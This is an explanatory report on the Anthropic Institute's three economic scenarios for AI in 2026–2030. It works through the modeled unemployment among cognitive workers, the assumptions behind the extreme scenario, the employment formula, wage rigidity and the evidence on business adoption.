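# Unemployment and job changes among cognitive workers in the Anthropic Institute's AI scenarios

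## What the extreme scenario says about jobs

The Anthropic Institute's AI scenarios are three calculated paths for the US economy between 2026 and 2030, each with its own assumptions about how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it. In the most severe, the "extreme change" scenario, 11.9 percent of the American labor force is unemployed at the start of 2030, compared with 3.8 percent in normal times. Among workers from cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), the rate is 17.9 percent, compared with the normal 2.9 percent.

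Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, calculated these figures with a model of the US economy, a system of equations that they solve month by month. They compare the result with recent peaks in annual unemployment, which were just under 10 percent after the global financial crisis and about 8 percent in the Covid-19 recession.

This working paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, the research arm of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the Institute, which took in the company's existing economics team. According to Anthropic, Anton Korinek joined that team on leave from the University of Virginia to study how very powerful AI could change economic activity. Charles Jones, who works on economic growth, is on leave from Stanford, according to a notice from SIEPR, the university's economic policy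 institute, titled *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. The other authors are Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. All five work for a company that sells AI, though they state that the views are their own. Economists including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Ben Moll commented on a draft, and Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

Anthropic put the same model online in an interactive "scenario explorer", *What will our economic future look like?* Visitors answer questions about what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it, how much it will do by itself, how much time it will save and how long a displaced worker will need to find a new job. The page then shows the GDP, wages and unemployment that follow from those answers. The page uses the term "knowledge workers" for people in cognitive occupations.

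### Conditional results, with no odds attached

Korinek and colleagues write that the scenarios "are not predictions", and they give none of them a probability. The 11.9 percent figure describes what would happen if AI advanced as the extreme scenario assumes and the economy worked as the model does. McCrory told Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the scenarios are "not like an inexorable march."

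Anthropic reports that the paper's early readers disagreed about how seriously to take the extreme scenario. Some thought it "better read as a thought experiment than a scenario", while others thought the mildest scenario understates what is already visible in the data. Anthropic expects that the extreme scenario would require both self-improving AI systems and fast adoption in knowledge work. The paper maintains that nobody can yet rule out any of the three scenarios. The paper cannot settle the dispute because its inputs for 2030 are assumptions.

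In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. The gain in the middle scenario is about 8 percent, in line with the forecasts that banks and consulting firms circulated in 2023. The authors found nothing comparable to the extreme scenario outside the literature on AI-driven growth explosions, which includes the "AI 2027" narrative.

The public's expectations are also milder than the extreme scenario. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults the explorer's questions, and Korinek and colleagues ran the model on the responses of the 3,259 people who answered every question for 2030. The median overall unemployment rate was 4.6 percent, and even at the 75th percentile the rate for cognitive workers was 8 percent. By Anthropic's count, around a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario. These results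 are evidence only of opinion, and they are indirect because the survey did not ask respondents to forecast unemployment.

The model also leaves out some forces. One large omission, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, is that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce without accounting for whether people who have lost their incomes can still buy it.

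### Who counts as a cognitive worker

The model has two groups of workers. Korinek and colleagues sort jobs using the Standard Occupational Classification, a federal government coding scheme that gives each broad family of occupations a two-digit number.

- **Cognitive occupations** (twelve families): management (11), business and financial operations (13), computer and mathematical (15), architecture and engineering (17), science (19), community and social service (21), legal (23), education and libraries (25), arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (27), healthcare practitioners and technicians (29), sales (41), and office and administrative support (43).
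- **All other occupations** (ten families): production (51), construction and extraction (47), transportation and moving (53), installation, maintenance and repair (49), farming, fishing and forestry (45), food preparation and serving (35), personal care (39), building and grounds cleaning and maintenance (37), protective service (33), and healthcare support (31).

The first group is broader than the word "cognitive" suggests. It includes programmers, accountants and lawyers, but also supermarket cashiers, letter carriers and registered nurses, even though the explorer names nursing as a job that displaced coders might move into. The second group includes electricians, truck drivers, cooks and home health aides.

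Cognitive occupations employed 62.4 percent of American workers in 2025, or about 102 million of the 163.5 million people employed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, management, professional and related jobs made up 43.6 percent of employment. That leaves 18.8 percent for sales and office work. The 102 million and 18.8 percent figures are calculations from published data and do not appear in the paper.

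The scenarios base the division between cognitive and other occupations on how people use AI now. An occupation's "observed exposure" is the share of its working time that goes to tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude, with merely assistive use counting half. The average score is 0.22 in the cognitive group and 0.01 in the other. Claude is only one assistant among several, but the authors note that surveys of AI use and ratings of which tasks AI could do show the same concentration. This evidence gives decent support for dividing occupations into these two large groups.

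The model does not distinguish between occupations or pay levels within each group. The authors acknowledge that exposure varies widely among cognitive jobs, but in the model a cashier and a software engineer earn the same wage and face the same risk of a layoff. The 17.9 percent figure is an average across all cognitive workers, and the model cannot show which of them would fare worst.

### Unemployment in normal times

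*Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, contains the official definitions for the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. People are unemployed if they had no job in the survey week, were available for work and had made at least one active effort to find a job in the previous four weeks. People on temporary layoff who expect a recall also count. The labor force is everyone aged 16 or over who is employed or unemployed, excluding the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force. People who have given up looking are left out of both numbers, whereas all jobless workers in the model keep searching.

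By these definitions, the unemployment rate for 2025 was 4.3 percent, or 7.3 million people in a labor force of 170.8 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. Korinek and colleagues take their normal rate of 3.8 percent from the same survey and year. The two rates probably differ because the model assigns every unemployed person to the group they last worked in, and some have never worked. There were 770,000 unemployed people who had never worked in 2025, according to the Bureau's *Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment*. Removing them from both the unemployed and the labor force lowers the rate to about 3.8 percent. This explanation is inferred from the government's tables and does not appear in the paper. If it is right, 11.9 percent should be compared with 3.8 percent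 rather than with the headline rate in the news. In the 2025 labor force, 11.9 percent would be roughly 20 million people, a figure that is also not from the paper.

The 2.9 percent unemployment rate for cognitive workers comes from the model's starting position. In normal times, 0.63 percent of employed cognitive workers leave their jobs each month, against 1.40 percent of other workers. As a result, although the cognitive group is much larger, it accounts for 1.76 points of the 3.8 percent of the labor force that is between jobs at any moment, while other workers account for 2.08 points. Dividing each number by its group's share of the labor force gives unemployment rates of 2.9 and 5.4 percent. The official rate for management and professional workers alone was 2.5 percent in 2025, so 2.9 percent looks reasonable for a group that also includes sales and office staff. Cognitive workers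 begin with about half the unemployment rate of everyone else, and in the extreme scenario their rate ends at six times its normal level.

### The three scenarios side by side

The authors measure wages and GDP against a different baseline, the "no-AI path", which is the course the modeled economy would take if AI had no effect on it. On that path, GDP grows by 2 percent a year and wages by about 1.7 percent. A wage "11.5 percent below the no-AI path" is less than 11.5 percent below today's wage, because wages would have risen without AI. Three and a half years of that growth would have raised pay by about 6 percent, so cognitive workers in the extreme scenario earn roughly 6 percent less in 2030 than in mid-2026. Both 6 percent figures are calculations from the paper's growth rate; the authors say only that the wage is "slightly lower".

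In the modest scenario, AI has about the same effect on the economy as the internet. In the substantial scenario, it matters more than the internet or the railroad, but people still do most knowledge work without it. In the extreme scenario, AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks, and by 2030 it does nearly half of today's cognitive work, almost always without a human partner.

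| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in cognitive occupations, against mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations, against the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations, against the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
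| GDP, against the no-AI path | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

From the substantial to the extreme scenario, the gain in GDP roughly quadruples, while the rise in overall unemployment above its normal level grows tenfold, from 0.8 to 8.1 percentage points. In the substantial scenario, unemployment is 4.6 percent, which is ordinary by American standards, even though almost 4 percent of cognitive jobs have gone. Only the extreme scenario produces mass unemployment, so anyone who cites Korinek and colleagues for that prospect is relying on that scenario's assumptions.

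Pay in construction, transport, food service and the other unaffected occupations rises in every scenario. In the extreme one, it ends a third higher than it would have been without AI, because demand for this work grows and too few people have moved into it. Almost all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, because they start from the same figures for AI's reach and use in mid-2026.

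### From AI to unemployment

In the extreme scenario, AI takes over tasks such as reviewing contracts, so employers need fewer people to do the same cognitive work. The economy also produces more, which raises demand for workers whose jobs AI does not touch, such as builders, drivers and cooks, and some cognitive workers have to change occupation. In the model, cognitive pay falls too slowly for employers to keep everybody, so they lay off the workers they do not want at the current wage. If pay fell far enough at once, there would be hardly any layoffs. The laid-off workers must then find jobs, mostly outside their old field. This is slow because they are at a disadvantage in a new field, as a former software engineer is when applying for an electrician's job, and because employers need time to advertise the extra positions. Unemployment rises above its normal level by the number of people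 whom cognitive occupations have let go and other occupations have not yet hired.

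## Working out how many workers have to change occupation

The calculation begins with the number of people who would have to leave cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues derive it from "target employment", the number of workers each group of occupations would employ if people could move freely between the groups and everyone earned the same wage. Actual employment adjusts to the target with a delay, and the size of the problem depends on the gap between the two. In the extreme scenario, about one in seven members of the labor force has to switch from cognitive work to other work by 2030.

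### The five inputs

The model treats the economy as a very large number of separate pieces of work. Reviewing contracts is a task, and a single contract review is one "instance" of it. AI is adopted instance by instance, so at any time AI reviews some contracts but not others. Five inputs describe how far adoption has gone and how it affects the people involved.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
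|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, as a share of all work (m) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Share of those tasks actually done with AI (d) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Productivity gain per task, in logarithms (a) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share: AI does the work outright, not with a worker (ψ) | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Reinstatement ratio: new human tasks per task automated (ρ) | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

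A gain of 0.30 raises the productivity of a piece of work by about 35 percent, a gain of 0.45 raises it by about 57 percent, and a gain of 0.80 more than doubles it. All the 2030 values are assumptions. The evidence informs the starting values and the plausible range.

The starting share of tasks that AI can affect is 0.14, the average observed-exposure score across all occupations. Korinek and colleagues consider this conservative because tasks with little Claude use count as zero and the data date from late 2025. Their three values for 2030 range from the low end to near the high end of published ratings of which tasks AI could feasibly do. Since AI affects only cognitive tasks in the model, these values amount to 32, 48 and 80 percent of cognitive work.

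In the Morning Consult survey, this input depends heavily on the question asked. The median respondent expected AI to match a skilled professional on six of eight sample tasks by 2030, which translates to 71 percent of cognitive work. But when cognitive workers were asked what share of their own hours would go to tasks AI could do about as well as they could, the median answer was 27 percent.

The authors base their starting value for the share of tasks done with AI on the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The authors chose a much lower starting value, 10 percent, because firms that adopt AI use it for few tasks and only some of the time. They were right to adjust downward, though how far to adjust is a judgment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026)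 found a similar gap between having AI and relying on it in a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of all work that AI performs, alone or with a person. That share was 1.4 percent in mid-2026. In the extreme scenario it rises more than twentyfold, to 30 percent, over the next three and a half years.

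The initial productivity gains are based on field trials and the experience of firms at the frontier. An earlier Anthropic study used conversations with Claude to estimate a gain of 1.6, or roughly a fivefold speed-up. The initial gains are about a quarter of that estimate, and even the extreme scenario's gain of 0.80 is half of it.

The automation share also draws on Claude data. Users delegate the work to Claude in about half of the use on the Claude.ai website, and in about three quarters of the use through the interface that lets companies build Claude into their own software. The extreme scenario's share of 0.90 represents a world in which AI agents normally work alone. But delegating a request to Claude is not quite the same as removing a task from somebody's job, and businesses describe their use differently. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before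 It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of Census research, reports that two thirds of the firms that use AI do so mainly to augment their workers' tasks.

Reinstatement is the creation of new work for people. For a nurse, Anthropic's examples are checking how well an AI triages patients and reviewing a care plan that an AI has proposed. Korinek and colleagues rely on a 2019 study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the US between 1947 and 1987, but were about half as numerous between 1987 and 2017. The modest scenario continues the more recent pattern. The extreme scenario assumes that no new tasks are created, which was not the case in either period.

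### From the inputs to a number of people

The paper's formula for target employment outside cognitive work, rearranged here from its logarithmic form, is:

target employment ÷ starting employment = 1 ÷ (1 − m × d × [1 − ρψ − (1 − ψ) × e^(−(1 − σ)a)])

The only new symbol is σ, the elasticity across tasks, which is set at 0.5. It measures how strongly buyers shift toward a task when it becomes cheaper relative to others.

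The human work that remains equals all the work that people did before AI, set to 1, minus the part that AI now performs, m × d, plus the new tasks created for people and the labor that workers still put into the tasks they do with AI. The same number of workers is now spread over less work, so every task that AI does not affect ends up with more people doing it, including all the tasks in construction, transport, food service and the other unaffected occupations.

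Demand draws people into the unaffected occupations. Anthropic suggests that if AI speeds up designs and permits, more construction projects will go ahead and builders will employ more people. In the model, employment in the unaffected occupations rises one for one with the economy's output, though higher wages limit the increase.

With an elasticity of 0.5, clients buy more of a task when it gets cheaper, but not enough more to keep all its workers busy. If a worker's productivity rises by 0.80 in logarithms, as in the extreme scenario, each contract review needs only 45 percent of the labor it used to. If clients ordered the same number of reviews, 55 percent of the labor would be free for other work. But because reviews are cheaper, clients order about 49 percent more of them. The work therefore still takes 67 percent of the original labor, and only a third becomes available. Measured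 in logarithms, half of the saving goes into doing more of the same task.

When AI does a task outright, all the labor leaves it, however small the cost saving. The elasticity therefore matters little in the extreme scenario, where workers keep only a tenth of the work that AI performs. Estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 in the formula lowers the increase in target employment elsewhere only from 39 to 37 percent.

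### The extreme case, step by step

In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 50 percent of all work, and people use it for 60 percent of that. This is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of all work, or about 48 percent of cognitive work. AI takes over nine tenths of this work entirely, or 27 percent of all work, and no new tasks replace it. Workers do the remaining 3 percent with AI's help, which takes as much labor as 2 percent of all work did before.

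People are left with the 70 percent of the original work that AI has not touched plus those 2 percent, or 72 percent in total. Spreading the same workforce over 72 percent of the work puts 1 ÷ 0.72 = 1.39 times as many people on each untouched task, so target employment in the other occupations rises by 39 percent. Those occupations employ 37.6 percent of workers, or 36.2 percent of the labor force, which includes the normally unemployed. A 39 percent increase on that base is 14.1 percent of the labor force.

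The same steps give much smaller numbers in the milder scenarios. Of the table's results, only the shares of all work that AI performs appear in the paper. The rest are calculated from the paper's formula and inputs. The last row applies the percentages to the 2025 labor force of 170.8 million.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
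| Share of cognitive work that AI performs | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Rise in target employment elsewhere | 1.3% | 7.9% | 38.9% |
| Share of the labor force that has to move | 0.5% | 2.9% | 14.1% |
| Number of people | 0.8 million | 4.9 million | 24 million |

These totals count from 2024, before large language models came into wide use. Even in the extreme scenario, only about half a percentage point of the shift happens before mid-2026.

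AI frees far more labor than has to leave cognitive occupations. In the extreme case, it frees 28 percent of the employed workforce from their former tasks, and nearly half of that labor returns to cognitive work that AI has not reached. In the model, a bookkeeper who becomes a sales clerk stays within the cognitive group and needs no search or retraining. The 14.1 percent figure therefore includes only people who move between the two groups, and the number changing jobs would be considerably higher.

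Results of this kind depend heavily on the inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known 2024 papers, one by Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula for AI's effect on productivity, but they reach very different conclusions because their inputs differ. Changing one input of the extreme scenario at a time shows which inputs matter for jobs. These figures are also calculated from the formula, not taken from the paper.

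| Change to the extreme scenario | Share of the labor force that has to move |
|---|---|
| No change | 14.1% |
| Productivity gain of 0.30 instead of 0.80 | 13.7% |
| Automation share of 0.50 instead of 0.90 | 9.0% |
| People use AI for 40% of the tasks it can affect, instead of 60% | 8.3% |
| One new task for every two automated, instead of none | 6.1% |
| One new task for every task automated | 0.4% |

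The number of workers who have to change occupation depends most on the reinstatement ratio and hardly at all on the productivity gain, though that gain has a large effect on GDP. With the ratio that Acemoglu and Restrepo found for 1987–2017, the number falls by more than half, and with the one they found for 1947–87, almost nobody has to change occupation. The assumption that AI creates no new work for people is therefore one of the strongest behind the extreme result, and it has the least historical support.

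### Whether exposed occupations have to shrink

According to Anthropic, some of the economists who read the draft questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all, and thought they might grow. The model's formula always moves workers out of cognitive occupations as long as the elasticity is below one and new tasks do not outnumber automated ones, whatever the other inputs. No setting within the allowed ranges makes these occupations grow, so the reviewers' doubt is about how the model is built.

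Cognitive employment would grow only if new tasks outnumbered the automated ones, or if cheaper cognitive work raised demand so much that more people were needed to do it. Strong demand would not be enough by itself if AI worked alone most of the time. With a demand elasticity of 2 and the other extreme inputs unchanged, 11 percent of the labor force would still have to change occupation, a figure again calculated from the formula. The optimistic case also depends on AI working mainly alongside people, as two thirds of adopting firms say it does today.

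Firms' own reports are not enough to determine how many workers have to change occupation. The Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease, and 95.7 percent no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers two years earlier were almost the same.

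People's expectations of AI differ more than their experience of it so far. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years and raise productivity by 1.4 percent. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Even the executives' forecast is far from the extreme scenario and closer to the modest one. Firms have reported small changes while using AI lightly. Their reports are not evidence of what would happen if AI performed half of all cognitive work, but they also don't support the idea that a large shift is already under way.

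### Double-digit growth and self-improving AI

In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4 percent over the twelve months to the start of 2030. By comparison, broadband internet added about one percentage point a year to US growth in the late 1990s, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026).

Ben Moll, an economist who commented on the draft, disputes that growth this fast is coming soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. Their objection applies only to the extreme scenario, since the substantial scenario's 5.4 percent is only slightly above their baseline.

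Moll and Imas advise thinking about how rich an economy will become before thinking about its growth rate. Growth of only 4.7 percent a year would make an economy twice as rich in 15 years. In the extreme scenario, the US economy becomes 40 percent larger in three and a half years.

They do not argue that such growth is impossible. A standard textbook growth model can produce it, because automation replaces scarce labor with capital, which people can keep adding. But five conditions have to hold together:

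- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and development, so that technology itself improves explosively.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a similar position held by Charles Jones, one of the scenarios' authors. In a 2026 article, Jones wrote that AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era", but gave reasons to expect only a modest effect on growth in the medium term. This view doesn't conflict with the extreme scenario he helped write, which describes what would follow from its assumptions.

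The objection to the scenarios' rapid growth is weaker when applied to their job losses. The formula for target employment includes neither GDP nor the supply of capital. When Korinek and colleagues make capital much harder to add in the extreme scenario, the gain in GDP falls from 32 to 21 percent, but the number of workers who have to change occupation stays the same. Of the five conditions, fast automation across the economy affects that number most directly. If automation is slower or less widespread, fewer people have to change occupation. If investment falls short while automation goes ahead, the country could still have much of the displacement, but with far less growth.

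The model does not generate the self-improving AI (AI that helps build better AI) that Anthropic expects the extreme scenario to need. A larger economy helps research, but physical tasks hold it back, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The authors describe self-improvement as "hard-coded" into the productivity gain they choose for each scenario. A higher gain alone would change little for jobs. To affect jobs much, self-improvement would have to widen the range of tasks AI can do, or let it do more of them without people. More than one reviewer thought the authors may be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

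Recent progress makes that view easier to take seriously. Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, and cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AI can evidently do original research at the highest level. That is relevant to self-improvement, but it does not measure how much faster AI companies now develop their models. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute has tied a US GDP of $44 trillion in 2030, the extreme scenario's figure, to "singularity-like conditions". It also reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which roughly four fifths of each group expected no great change in the world between 2026 and the end of 2030.

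### How fast businesses are taking up AI

Highly capable AI displaces few people if businesses are slow to use it. According to Nolan, Clark told NPR that AI would keep improving "at a very, very fast and sustained rate" but would spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume.

In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent between September 21 and October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In the Bureau's data published up to October 22, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49 (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from AI in producing goods and services to AI in any business function, so older figures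 are not comparable.

On the paper's S-shaped curves, the ratio of suitable tasks done with AI to those done without it grows by a constant factor each year, about 1.3 in the modest scenario, 1.7 in the substantial and 2.1 in the extreme. Between the two Census readings, the ratio of businesses using AI to businesses not using it grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. On this evidence, which is this report's own calculation from the published figures, adoption is keeping pace with the substantial scenario and is clearly slower than the extreme one requires.

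Data from Ramp, a company that tracks what businesses spend on cards and invoices, suggest slower growth. The share of businesses paying for AI rose only 0.4 percentage points in a month, to 56.1 percent in August 2026. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Nolan that, apart from coding agents, AI companies had not yet built a product that meaningfully raises the productivity of most white-collar workers.

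Both sources count businesses, but the model uses the share of tasks. A law firm that goes from trying AI on a few contracts to using it on every contract counts as one user both before and after. The share of tasks could therefore be rising faster than the share of businesses, and would have to be for the extreme scenario's 60 percent to be possible by 2030.

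## Dividing the loss between lower pay and layoffs

By 2030 in the extreme scenario, cognitive work takes only about 55 percent of the labor it used to. Employers could keep nearly all their cognitive workers if pay fell far enough. Cheaper labor would lower the price of the analysis, sales calls and design work that AI has not taken over, so clients would order more of it and employers would assign more people to it. When Korinek and colleagues let pay fall freely, cognitive wages end up 42.2 percent below where they would be without AI, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Mass unemployment in the extreme scenario therefore depends on assumptions about how freely pay can fall, as well as about AI.

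The pay cut has to be so deep because buyers respond weakly to price. With the model's elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent cut in cognitive pay raises the number of cognitive workers that employers want by only about 5 percent. Lower pay doesn't win tasks back from AI either. In 2030 AI does an automated task for about 55 percent less than a worker would have cost, so it remains cheaper even after a 42 percent pay cut. Everyone has to crowd into the cognitive work that is left. (The percentages in this paragraph, apart from the 42 percent, and the 55 percent of labor above are calculations from the paper's parameters.)

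### How fast cognitive pay falls

The pay rule uses three wages. The common wage is what everybody would earn if people could move freely between the two groups. The clearing wage is the one at which employers would keep everyone still attached to cognitive occupations, including laid-off workers who have not yet found a job elsewhere. The third is the wage that employers actually pay, which moves toward the clearing wage a little each month:

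actual ÷ common = (last month's actual ÷ last month's common)^x × (clearing ÷ common)^(1 − x), where x = ξ^(1/12)

Wage rigidity, ξ, is the share of the gap that remains after a year. All three scenarios set it at 0.5, which makes x about 0.944, so pay closes 5.6 percent of the gap each month. If the clearing wage dropped to 40 percent below the common wage and stayed there, cognitive pay would be about 23 percent below the common wage after one year and 32 percent below after two.

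In the extreme scenario, the clearing wage falls as AI takes over more tasks, and recovers somewhat when displaced people find other work, because they no longer count as cognitive workers. Nearly four fifths of the growth in AI's share of work comes in 2028 and 2029, according to a calculation from the scenario's adoption curves, so pay has little time to adjust to the clearing wage before the scenario ends.

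The rule slows the growth of the gap between cognitive pay and the common wage, but it does not hold cognitive pay at its old level. AI raises the common wage in the extreme scenario, so if pay is very rigid, the cognitive workers who keep their jobs share in the increase while many of their colleagues lose theirs.

Korinek and colleagues adapted the rule from *Real Wage Rigidities and the New Keynesian Model* (Blanchard and Galí, 2005), which examines why central banks face a trade-off between stable inflation and stable output. In that paper, each period's wage is a weighted average of the previous period's wage and the wage at which people would be just willing to do the work. Blanchard and Galí called this an "admittedly ad-hoc but parsimonious" way to represent slow adjustment without deciding what causes it. Their basic conclusions also held when they derived a similar rule from wage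 decisions made at different times. But their rule describes the wage of a whole economy during ordinary shocks, so it can't be used to tell how fast pay would fall in one group of occupations that AI was taking over.

### Empty positions first, then layoffs

Each month, cognitive employers compare their current staff with the number they want at the going wage. They first leave the jobs of people who quit unfilled. If that is not enough, they lay off the rest:

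layoffs = excess staff − quits, or zero if quits are larger

In normal times, about six of every 1,000 cognitive workers quit each month. If employers want ten fewer people, they leave six positions empty and lay off four workers. If they want five fewer, they lay off nobody and advertise for one replacement.

Quits alone can shrink the cognitive workforce by about 7 percent a year. In the substantial scenario, target employment in cognitive occupations always falls more slowly than that, by at most about 0.2 percent a month, so the rule produces no layoffs. Unemployment among cognitive workers still rises from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, because everybody who quits in the model becomes unemployed for a time and there are fewer cognitive job openings.

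In the extreme scenario, target employment falls by about 1.2 percent a month during 2029, nearly twice the normal quit rate. People also quit less when jobs are hard to find, and the model ties 55 percent of normal quits to job prospects. If the job-finding rate halved, quits would drop by more than a quarter, and employers would have to lay off more people to reduce employment by the same amount. The monthly declines in these two scenarios are calculations from the paper's formulas.

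The idea behind the layoffs comes from *Do Matching Frictions Explain Unemployment?* (Michaillat, 2012). In Michaillat's model, some unemployment would remain even if employers and job seekers could find each other instantly, because there are not enough jobs at the going wage. This "job rationing" occurs because wages are somewhat rigid and each additional worker adds less to output than the one before, so employers stop hiring while people still want work. Michaillat found that rationing drives the rise in unemployment during recessions, when recruiting is easy and slow matching matters little.

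Jobs in cognitive occupations are rationed in the same way in the extreme scenario. An unemployed accountant who searches harder for another accounting job mostly gets ahead of other unemployed accountants. Unlike in a recession, though, employers in other occupations want many more workers. Mass unemployment therefore requires both sticky pay and slow matching of workers to jobs in those other occupations.

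### What different speeds of adjustment do

Korinek and colleagues ran the extreme scenario with four values of wage rigidity and left every other input unchanged. The half-life is the time pay takes to close half the gap.

| Extreme scenario in 2030 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 (baseline) | ξ = 0.75 | ξ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of the gap | none | 1 year | 2.4 years | about 7 years |
| Cognitive wage, against the no-AI path | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
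| Wage in all other occupations, against the no-AI path | +70.1% | +33.6% | +25.8% | +21.1% |
| Cognitive jobs, against mid-2026 | −1.3% | −21.5% | −25.9% | −28.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| GDP, against the no-AI path | +36.6% | +32.4% | +30.5% | +29.2% |

Making pay stickier than in the baseline raises cognitive unemployment by up to six percentage points, while making it fully flexible prevents the rise in unemployment. The paper has no runs with ξ, the stickiness of pay, between 0 and 0.5, so it doesn't show how quickly unemployment would fall if pay adjusted in, say, six months. Stickiness matters much less in the substantial scenario, where raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases cognitive unemployment only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent.

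Flexible pay saves jobs but lowers cognitive workers' combined earnings. In the baseline, these earnings are 31 percent below the no-AI path. Multiplying pay by jobs gives a loss of about 43 percent with fully flexible pay and about 27 percent at ξ = 0.9. Because employers respond weakly to cheaper labor, a pay cut lowers the earnings of people who would have kept their jobs by more than it raises the earnings of those it keeps employed. GDP is still highest with flexible pay, since fewer people are out of work.

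The flexible run probably exaggerates how far pay would fall. Cognitive workers and other workers start at the same wage, but by 2030 cognitive workers earn only about a third as much as the others. Hardly anyone leaves cognitive work in response, because quits, job search and advertised openings in the model do not depend on the pay gap. Real workers would have a strong reason to move, and each departure would reduce the downward pressure on cognitive wages.

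Real employers could also spread the loss differently among cognitive workers. Korinek and colleagues cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson in which automating the less expert tasks of a job raises the pay of the people who remain, while automating the expert tasks lowers it. The model cannot represent either case because it has one wage for all cognitive workers.

### Evidence on how fast pay would fall

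Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a value for ξ. The studies they cite suggest that pay is very rigid for people who keep their jobs, because employers reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it in dollar terms. If real pay can fall only through inflation, closing a large gap takes a decade, which suggests a value of ξ near 0.9.

In *Wage rigidity and job creation*, Haefke, Sonntag and van Rens (2013) used worker-level data from the Current Population Survey and found that pay for new hires, by contrast, moves almost one for one with productivity. In an earlier version, Haefke and colleagues concluded that pay is rigid in ongoing jobs but flexible at the start of new ones, and that this kind of rigidity doesn't affect hiring.

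The model uses a single wage for existing workers and new hires. Layoffs happen to people who already have jobs, so the evidence on ongoing pay seems more relevant, and it implies a value above 0.5 and more unemployment than in the baseline. Turnover has the opposite effect, because average pay falls when employers replace people who leave with lower-paid hires, even if nobody takes a pay cut.

The authors chose 0.5 because they think wages become less rigid when a shock is large, visible and permanent. They point out that cuts in dollar pay became common in 2009 and 2020, and that real wages fell by several percent within two years during the inflation of 2021–23. The last episode is weaker support than the other two, because prices rose faster than pay and employers did not have to cut anyone's dollar pay.

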